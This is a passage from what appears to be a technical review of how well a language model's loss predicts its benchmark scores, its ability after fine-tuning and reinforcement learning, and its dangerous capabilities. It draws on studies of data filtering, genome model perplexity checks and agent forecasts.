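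Direct prediction also has preconditions. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. They also trained a second series of models on C4 alone. Its scores on general questions followed the same kind of curve, but its scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so here too the constants apply only to one data mixture. The basic formula also assumes that enough compute leads to a perfect score, which mislabelled questions make impossible on some benchmarks.

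### Forecasts learned from other training runs

All these methods use a formula chosen in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to make the forecast. The network predicts a model's later benchmark scores from its scores in the first part of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of text. The network learned from 144 training runs on 24 datasets, each with results on 66 tasks.

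The network's average error on those tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves from average loss to accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss instead of a predicted one. The network's forecasts also held up better on unfamiliar models, including one that mixes attention with a recurrent design. On these models, the curves' error in points was about four times as large as on runs similar to those used to fit them. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

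But the network needs data from the first 20% of the target run, so it can't forecast scores before training starts. Training a large model that far is already expensive. The forecast could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

Hu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to using individual token losses, which an average conceals, but this contribution looks modest. On the ten benchmarks for which they list separate errors, the average error is 3.56 points for the S-shaped curves, 2.12 for a version of the network given no losses, and 1.81 for the full network. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the run's early scores. A version given average losses had an error of 2.77, worse than the version given none.

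Ge and colleagues use token losses in a different way. They keep the S-shaped curve but replace the average loss with a weighted one:

capability score = −(1 / characters) × Σ weight × log p(token given context)

The idea is that some tokens, such as the result of a calculation, reveal more about a skill than others. A language model with an added scoring layer assigns the weights. Ge and colleagues alternated between fitting the curve and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed each time, to bring the predicted benchmark scores closer to the real ones. They used more than 50 public models and only 550 examples of text, mostly from the benchmarks.

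They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points. They fitted the weights on smaller models of each series and tested them on larger ones, so these errors are for scores that weren't used in the fitting. However, the method improves only the second step. Computing the weighted loss requires running a finished or partly trained model. To forecast an untrained model's scores, researchers would first have to show that the weighted loss follows a scaling law.

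### Written answers

Multiple-choice benchmarks cover little of what people use language models for. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast success on problems where the model writes out a solution. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

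They related the logarithm of the pass rate to three predictors: compute, parameters together with training tokens, and the probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's own reference solutions. Using the last predictor is close to a two-step forecast with answer BPB. All three predicted the largest model's pass rate about equally well. With compute as the predictor and k at 1 or 100, the error settled at around 10% of the logarithm once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With an error of that size, the forecast for a model that solves 2% of problems would be about 1.4% or 3.0%.

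The reference solutions had one clear advantage on GSM8K. The constants of their formula hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. With the other predictors, the constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On MATH, the main constant for the reference solutions was stable over a factor of only about 100, a smaller range than for compute. Even with stable constants, a forecaster still has to predict what probability a model that doesn't exist yet will assign to the reference solutions.

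Schaeffer and colleagues have no explanation for why a single reference solution works so well when a problem has many correct ones. This may be partly because the Pythia models differ hugely in compute, so nearly every measure of quality improves together. By contrast, BPB on GSM8K was a poor guide when only the tokenizer varied.

Allowing more attempts changes the curve. On GSM8K, the fitted floor (the part of −log(pass rate) that no amount of compute would remove) vanished at about 100 attempts. On MATH it was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which would cap the pass rate at 64% however large the model. The formula fit the weak models it was derived from well, but the limit it implies deserves little trust, and stronger models have long since passed it.

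### Choosing training data from small runs

A developer comparing two data mixtures only needs to know which will score higher, and this is easier to forecast than the exact scores. If a shared error makes both forecasts 5 points too low, they still rank the mixtures correctly.

Meta used two-step forecasts to choose the training data mixture for Llama 3. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do, and picked the best candidate. It then trained a larger model on that candidate and checked its benchmark scores before settling on the mixture.

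DataDecide, a suite of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, can be used to test such choices. It includes models of many sizes trained on the same range of datasets, with saved versions from throughout training, so researchers can check whether the dataset that does best in small runs also does best at a larger size. Hu and colleagues trained their network on these runs. It correctly predicted which of two training configurations would end up with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-shaped curves and 50% for guessing. Even this easier kind of prediction is therefore not yet dependable, at least when the candidates are close.

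Comparing datasets by loss on a single text is particularly risky because the choice of text can change which dataset looks better, as Lourie and colleagues found with C4 and RedPajama. Loss on the answers to the relevant benchmarks is a better basis for comparison, provided that the training data doesn't contain those answers.

A benefit seen in a small model can also vanish in a large one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems to the last phase of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter model's results improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model's results barely changed. The large model apparently had the skill already, and Meta could not have learned this from the small runs.

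## Does a base model's loss predict its ability after further training?

Most models in use have had post-training, and many reason at length before they answer. Because post-training distorts a model's own BPB, researchers usually compare the finished model's ability with its base model's loss. Among models that share a design and data and differ mainly in size or length of training, those with lower base loss usually end up more capable after reinforcement learning. When models of equal size have different training recipes, the one with lower base loss can end up less capable. Evidence from comparisons across developers mostly concerns training compute instead of loss.

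### Models of equal size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, took a model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining in 50 ways. The variants differed in training objective, mixture of sources, and the filtering and labelling of documents. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether an indicator measured before fine-tuning predicted which variant did better afterwards.

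| Indicator | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with a few examples, documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have worked better than choosing the one with the lower. This probably has a systematic cause. Some variants were trained to fill in hidden spans instead of predicting the next token, which would raise their ordinary perplexity and may also have prepared them better for fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that were all trained to predict the next token, as most are. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on five indicators together. It was right on 73% to 75% of pairs and did worst when the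 two variants had similar scores.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher pretraining loss can do better after fine-tuning, even when the objective and data are the same. They varied only the weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters small, which is usually 0.1. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats per token. After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1, and 0.3 was best. At 4.5 bytes per token, the gap between the lowest and highest loss would be about 0.03 BPB.

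Models with lower loss still tended to score better after fine-tuning in these experiments, though each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by reducing overfitting and giving the model's internal representations a simpler structure. In their tests, a basic classifier identified a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the representations of models trained with higher weight decay.

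### When longer pretraining hurts

Longer pretraining normally lowers loss, but it can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B on conversations, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each parameter update) for each version. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. The fine-tuned 3-trillion-token version was no better than the one with half as much pretraining.

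These versions came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

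This can reverse the benefit of pretraining. Suppose that successive versions have losses of 2.60, 2.55 and 2.53, and that fine-tuning adds 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12. The final losses are 2.65, 2.62 and 2.65, so the middle version is best.

The researchers did not see the reversal in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough for the reversal to begin.

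Later work suggests that the training method matters as much as the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models to the same loss on the new task with different learning rates. Higher rates destroyed more of the models' general abilities. The researchers attribute overtraining to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which reduces loss but leaves the model in a sharper solution, where small parameter changes do more damage. This agrees with Liu, Xie and colleagues' finding that flatter solutions did better at equal loss.

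Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when the pretraining learning rate stayed constant, even though lowering it could give better results before fine-tuning. Comparing base losses can therefore favour a model simply because its developer lowered the learning rate further.

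Changes to fine-tuning can also reduce the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less overtraining in OLMo-1B when the switch to the new data is gradual or when some pretraining text stays in the mix. Overtraining is a risk under common settings, but these results don't establish a fixed limit on how long a model should train.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's good answers, so the model must already produce some. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model's value for later training depends on whether it is likely to produce good answers within a reasonable number of attempts. They call this coverage, and a model's average loss does not always show it.

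Consider two invented models and a benchmark with one correct answer per question. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 1/16 on every question, so its loss is always 4 bits. Model B gives it 1/2 on half the questions and 1/128 on the others. Its losses are 1 and 7 bits, which also average 4. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the questions:

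| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 23% | 64% | 98% |
| Model B | 25% | 48% | 56% | 70% |

Model B is four times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but Model A does better with 16 or more. Model A is the better choice for someone who can check answers and make 64 attempts, even though the models have the same loss and B has the higher ordinary score.

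Chen and colleagues measure how often coverage fails. For N attempts, the failure rate is the share of answers in the data for which

probability in the data / probability given by the model ≥ N

If the data always contains the correct answer, this ratio is 16 for Model A and either 2 or 128 for Model B. At N = 8, coverage fails on all of A's answers and half of B's. At N = 64, it fails on none of A's but still half of B's. A model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible on that data, is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it reflects the ratio's typical size. Coverage depends instead on how many answers have a very large ratio.

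A sufficiently low loss does guarantee coverage. The researchers prove that, for N of at least e,

failure rate ≤ excess loss / ln(N/e)

where the excess loss is in nats and covers the whole answer. But this quantity adds up over tokens. With an excess of only 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has an excess loss of 20 nats, and the formula guarantees a failure rate of 50% only after more than 10^17 attempts.

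Their main theorem shows that training on next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even while the excess loss remains large, which explains why models can do much better than this guarantee. Suppose an answer makes up 1% of the data but happens not to occur in 50 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. Its expected loss is then infinite, but coverage fails on only that 1% of the data.

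In their experiment on a reasoning task with graphs, the excess loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The saved version with the lowest loss therefore did worse over many attempts than the version chosen by a tournament. For each pair of versions, the tournament counts the held-out answers to which one version gives at least N times the probability that the other does. It selects the version whose highest count against it is smallest.

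The theory has important limits. Coverage cannot be measured directly because nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text. The proofs assume the pretraining data contains good answers, and they apply to picking the best of N attempts. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues rely on other experiments and say the minimum requirements are unclear. Like answer BPB, their measure depends on the exact wording of a solution, which makes it strict for reasoning tasks.

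### Gains from reinforcement learning

A practical substitute for coverage is pass-at-k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model from successive stages of pretraining. Versions with a higher pass-at-k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass-at-k after it. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that, among robot control models with similar success rates on one attempt, those with higher success rates over many attempts improved more with further training. This did not extend to much earlier versions with lower success on one attempt, whose ranking could depend on the task and the amount of further training.

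Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining loss itself, using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, with each move written as four tokens. They then fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, on written-out sequences of candidate moves. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the models only for solving a whole chess puzzle. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results roughly followed

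success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(C / 10^20)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, f is a fitted curve, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. Lower pretraining loss went with higher success at every level of C. The rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 at 10^16 operations to −0.99 at 10^20. Loss predicted success after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted success before it.

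Loss did not fully predict how fast a model improved, because g depended mainly on the amount of pretraining text. g had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Two models with equal loss could therefore improve at different rates if one was larger and the other had been trained on more games.

Reinforcement learning also helped much less when the models had 16 attempts per puzzle. The larger models' success rate with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard ones, it sometimes reinforced correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones. However, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that direct reinforcement learning raised success on GSM8K with both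 1 and 32 attempts.

Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship between loss and final success across 14 checkpoints of a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, saved between 10 and 200 billion training tokens. This extends the result to ordinary language, but all the checkpoints came from one run, so anything else that improved steadily during pretraining would also have predicted the final scores. The chess correlation has the same pooling problem as the studies of released models, so it is weak evidence that a small difference in loss would identify the better of two training recipes.

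The fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning can also change the outcome. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gave copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B different amounts of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The copies that scored highest on one attempt after fine-tuning scored lowest after reinforcement learning. Too much fine-tuning had made their answers nearly identical, which left little to learn from because the reinforcement learning method compares different attempts at the same problem. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the ranking stayed the same. All copies of a model share the same base loss, so that loss could not have predicted the differences between them.

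### More attempts at test time

A model's usefulness also depends on how much compute each answer can use. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss over k attempts = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here the loss is the average of −log(pass-at-k). Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. The researchers compared small models trained for very long with models chosen by the standard approach, which minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. All had the same training compute and the same compute per question. The numbers of attempts below follow from the parameter counts.

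| Task | Small model, long training | Model chosen by the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 attempts) |
| SciQ (science questions), fine-tuned | 66.8% (84 million, 12 attempts) | 57.6% (347 million, 3 attempts) |
| OpenBookQA, fine-tuned | 2.6% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 0.4% (901 million, 1 attempt) |

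The small models did better on all eight tasks before fine-tuning and on all three tested afterwards. Fine-tuning made the best amount of pretraining somewhat less extreme, as Springer and colleagues' results would suggest, but did not remove their advantage. Ranking models by loss therefore puts the wrong model first if users can easily make many attempts and recognise a correct answer.

All these models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and some of the scores were very low. Repeated attempts also differ from a single long chain of reasoning. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to consider more alternatives but barely improved how far ahead they looked, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. It remains uncertain how much a given improvement in base loss helps a large model that reasons at length.

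### Models from different developers

Post-training varies widely between developers, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate attainable scores instead of typical ones. Using thousands of public models, they fitted S-shaped curves to the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They then tested each curve on models released in the following period. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA, no more than about 4% of the newer models scored above the curve.

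The estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard MATH problems kept rising, from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Base models also improved, so post-training accounts for only part of these gains. But base models already scored close to the estimated best on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH, so their scores predict final ability better in knowledge than in mathematics.

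On later models, the curve based on compute had an average error only about a fifth lower than that of a constant limit that ignored compute. The curve also describes the best models at each level of compute, so it doesn't reliably predict an individual model's score.

Base loss could in principle predict ability after post-training better than compute does, because it also reflects the quality of the data and the training. But post-training can lead models with nearly equal base BPB to score very differently, as it probably did with Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 8B. To separate the effect of the base model from that of post-training, researchers could give public base models from many developers the same post-training and compare the resulting scores with the models' base BPB.

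## Does loss predict dangerous capabilities?

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer systems. Loss gives a rough idea of how much hazardous knowledge a model has if its developer trained it on ordinary, unfiltered text. It can be badly misleading if the developer removed material on a dangerous subject from the training data or added more.

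Anyone who uses loss to judge danger relies on at least one of these claims:

- Models with lower loss have greater general ability.
- Models with greater general ability have more dangerous abilities.
- Models with lower loss on text about a dangerous subject are more capable in that subject.

The evidence on released models supports the first claim when the models range widely in ability. The other two claims need separate evidence, and little of it comes from BPB.

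### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a common test of hazardous knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover material that experts consider related to weapons or attacks but not harmful in itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks, including WMDP, mostly reflect general ability.

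They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then calculated

capability score = Σ weight × standardised benchmark score

with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. (Statisticians call the result the first principal component.) This single number captured 71% of the variation in the models' scores. The table shows how closely the models' order on WMDP matched their order by capability score and by training compute.

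| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with capability score | Rank correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a high WMDP score as unsafe, but the correlations are strong regardless of sign. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.675 with each other, although that comparison favors WMDP because a score that combines 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them.

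The models ranged from Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, so the correlations have the same pooling problem as the studies of BPB. They show that a much stronger model usually has more knowledge of hazardous subjects, but they don't show that this holds when one of two similar models is only slightly stronger.

The form of the test may also explain part of the result. Like several of the 12 benchmarks, WMDP is multiple-choice, and some of its questions are easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A generally capable model may pick up such shortcuts without knowing more biology.

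Knowledge is also only part of what makes a chat model dangerous, since a model can refuse to share what it knows. Ren and colleagues tested the models against three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to bypass safety training. More capable models resisted somewhat less well, but the rank correlations between capability and resistance were only −0.28 to −0.43. General ability is therefore a much better guide to what a model knows than to whether it will refuse, and we cannot tell from a base model's loss how its developer will later train it to refuse.

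Ren and colleagues did not measure loss, so getting from loss to danger means combining two correlations, and two strong correlations can combine into a weaker one. If loss has a correlation of size a with general ability, and general ability has a correlation of size b with hazardous knowledge, then the correlation between loss and hazardous knowledge has a size between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

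Huang and colleagues found a correlation of magnitude 0.93 between bits per character and average benchmark scores. If that figure and the 0.875 for biology were the same type of correlation, measured on the same models, the correlation between loss and hazardous biology knowledge could have a magnitude anywhere from 0.64 to 0.99. At the lower end, loss would explain only about 40% of the variation in that knowledge.

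### Removing a subject from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately separated hazardous knowledge from general ability by filtering pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data for one model unfiltered and removed documents that seemed related to biological threats from the rest. The strict filter removed every document flagged by a list of suspicious terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The lenient filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and removed fewer.

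| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Strict filter, then lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

The hazardous-biology columns use a filtered set of WMDP questions. The researchers had removed unsuitable ones, such as those that other models could answer without seeing the question. In the second of these columns, the evaluators compare the length-adjusted perplexity of each answer rather than showing the model all the options together. This is close to choosing the answer with the lowest BPB.

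Guessing gives 25% in both columns. The filters removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in the first format and nearly all of it in the second, while the general scores hardly fell. O'Brien and colleagues measured general ability with benchmarks rather than BPB. The benchmark in the table most similar to a loss is LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and neither filtered model did worse on it.

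Overall BPB would probably miss such a difference. Suppose that 0.5% of a test text concerns the dangerous subject, and that filtering raises a model's loss on that part by 0.40 BPB. The average over the whole text then rises by 0.005 × 0.40, or 0.002 BPB. That is a third of the gap between Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2, and too small for anyone to notice. The reverse case is more worrying. If someone trains a model on extra hazardous material, its loss on that material could drop a lot while its overall BPB barely changes.

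Even loss on the dangerous subject would not capture everything a filtered model can do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. A model that can search for information may therefore be able to use knowledge it never learned. However, the filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining.

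In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training text, and for others they removed only the medical tokens. They then measured loss separately on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from unrelated fields.

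To express the size of the effect, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest models, removing documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. A large slowdown can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 5% (an invented figure), a 30-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 8% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 22% higher.

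The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line downwards. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained. But token filtering had a larger effect than document filtering at every size, and both effects grew with model size.

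Filtering raised the models' loss on medical text and also reduced their medical ability. After further training to answer questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and no worse than the unfiltered model on other subjects. Models trained with token filtering also answered consumers' health questions correctly about a tenth as often. Rathi and Radford ran these tests because one version of their method acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so a high loss alone might exaggerate what the model had failed to learn. Their results support using loss on specialized text to detect a large gap in knowledge, but don't show that a small difference in loss would correspond to a difference in ability.

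### Perplexity checks in genome models

Developers of biological models have used loss on specialized text as a safety check. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts DNA one letter at a time, the way a language model predicts text. Each letter is one byte and one token, so the model's loss in bits per token equals its BPB. DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4 and a BPB of 2.

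Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They wanted to release the model publicly without giving people a tool for designing dangerous viruses. Before the release, they confirmed that the model had high perplexity on the excluded genomes.

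Brixi and colleagues also tested whether the high perplexity went with poor performance on a practical task. Evo 2 can often predict which mutations will damage a protein, because it gives the damaged version a lower probability. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, its probabilities had no correlation with laboratory measurements, so high perplexity did go with poor performance in the released model. They warned that further training for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

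Later tests supported that warning. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that high perplexity at release did not mean the relevant knowledge was absent or always hard to restore. A perplexity check measures only the model as tested, which is not enough when anyone can download the model and change it. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted further training much better, so confidence in one kind of filtered model does not justify confidence in another.

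High perplexity on sequences excluded from training doesn't prove that the exclusion caused it, because some sequences are harder to predict than others. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* examines this problem in a model that predicts the building blocks of proteins. There are 20 common building blocks, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a perplexity of 20.

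| Proteins | Median perplexity |
|---|---|
| From cells, published before the model's release | 3.2 |
| From cells, published after its release | 5.3 |
| From viruses | 15.3 |

The model could not have trained on the proteins in the middle row, yet it predicted them far better than viral ones. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap is not mainly due to whether the model had seen a protein. Newly published proteins often resemble older ones, so this comparison may understate the effect of having no similar examples. Still, a developer who measured only the filtered model might think the filter caused a high perplexity that the model would have had without it.

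The remedy is to train a second model of the same size on the full data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this design and calculates

difference = loss of the filtered model − loss of the full model

on the same held-out sequences. A positive difference means that filtering made the predictions worse. Because both models face the same sequences, the natural difficulty of those sequences cancels out. The comparison also includes related sequences that stayed in the training data, which makes it possible to see whether the damage is limited to what the developer removed. Training a second model is affordable at the 650 million parameters used there, but it would double the cost of a large one.

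Lower perplexity doesn't always mean greater ability in biology, either. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models predict the effects of mutations best when they give natural proteins a moderate probability, and that models beyond a certain size got worse at the task. Perplexity close to that of guessing is thus good evidence that a model, in its present state, can do little with a set of sequences. Well below that level, perplexity is a poor way to rank models by ability.

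The check doesn't require access to the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, points out that secret datasets leave outsiders uncertain about what a model can do. If the model itself is public, outsiders can at least measure its perplexity on the sequences that concern them.

### Forecasts of what agents can do

Knowledge tests leave out much of what worries developers. A cyberattack, for example, takes many steps, and a model that carries it out has to use tools and recover from its mistakes. Models that work in this way are called agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well they would do on three benchmarks by January 2026:

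- SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real faults in software
- Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges
- RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning and gives human experts a score of 1

The forecasts don't use loss, because the developers of the strongest models rarely publish it. They start from a model's release date and predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A second formula turns the rating into a benchmark score:

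Elo = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first formula only to models that were the best available when they came out, because they wanted to forecast the best performance at a given time. They fitted the second to every model they had data for.

They had chosen this method after testing six on 38 older models and six ordinary benchmarks. Each time, they fitted the formulas to earlier models and used them to predict the scores of later models. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

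| Step in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score is a first principal component, like the capability score of Ren and colleagues. It gave the best forecasts, but the benchmark results it needs were less widely available than Elo ratings, which existed for almost every leading model. Release date predicted better than compute whenever the forecast included an intermediate step, probably because release date also reflects improvements in algorithms.

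The compute column depends indirectly on loss. Some developers train small models for an unusually long time, which makes their raw compute hard to compare with that of other models. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used a published scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and training data, then calculated the least compute that would reach that loss. They did not measure the losses, so any error in the scaling law carries over into the compute figures.

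There were two forecasts for the agent benchmarks. One assumed a simple setup with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and the other assumed the best published setups. The setup already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setups |
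|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best setups was a little too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the forecast and within the method's typical error. The forecast for a simple setup was far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using little more than a command line and a file editor, scored 77.2% in September 2025, 23 points above the forecast for January 2026.

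On Cybench, even the higher forecast seems to have been too low. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges given ten attempts at each. Ten attempts produce a higher score than one, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain. But an attacker can usually try more than once, so the ten-attempt score is relevant to the danger.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they had fitted them mostly to models that didn't reason at length before answering. Training models to reason this way added ability that neither the older trend nor a base model's loss could reflect. The forecasts also put the most likely date for agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help to a company that needs to prepare safeguards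 in advance.

### Effective compute and when to test again

Since nobody can forecast dangerous abilities reliably, developers have to test for them, and they need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Several companies have based such rules on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose that a company's older models follow the usual scaling law, loss = E + A / C^α. A new model with better algorithms will have a lower loss than the law predicts for its compute. Its effective compute is the amount that the older method would have needed to reach the same loss:

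effective compute = (A / (loss − E))^(1/α)

The slowdown that Rathi and Radford calculated is the same idea in reverse, because filtering made their models perform as if they had been trained with less compute.

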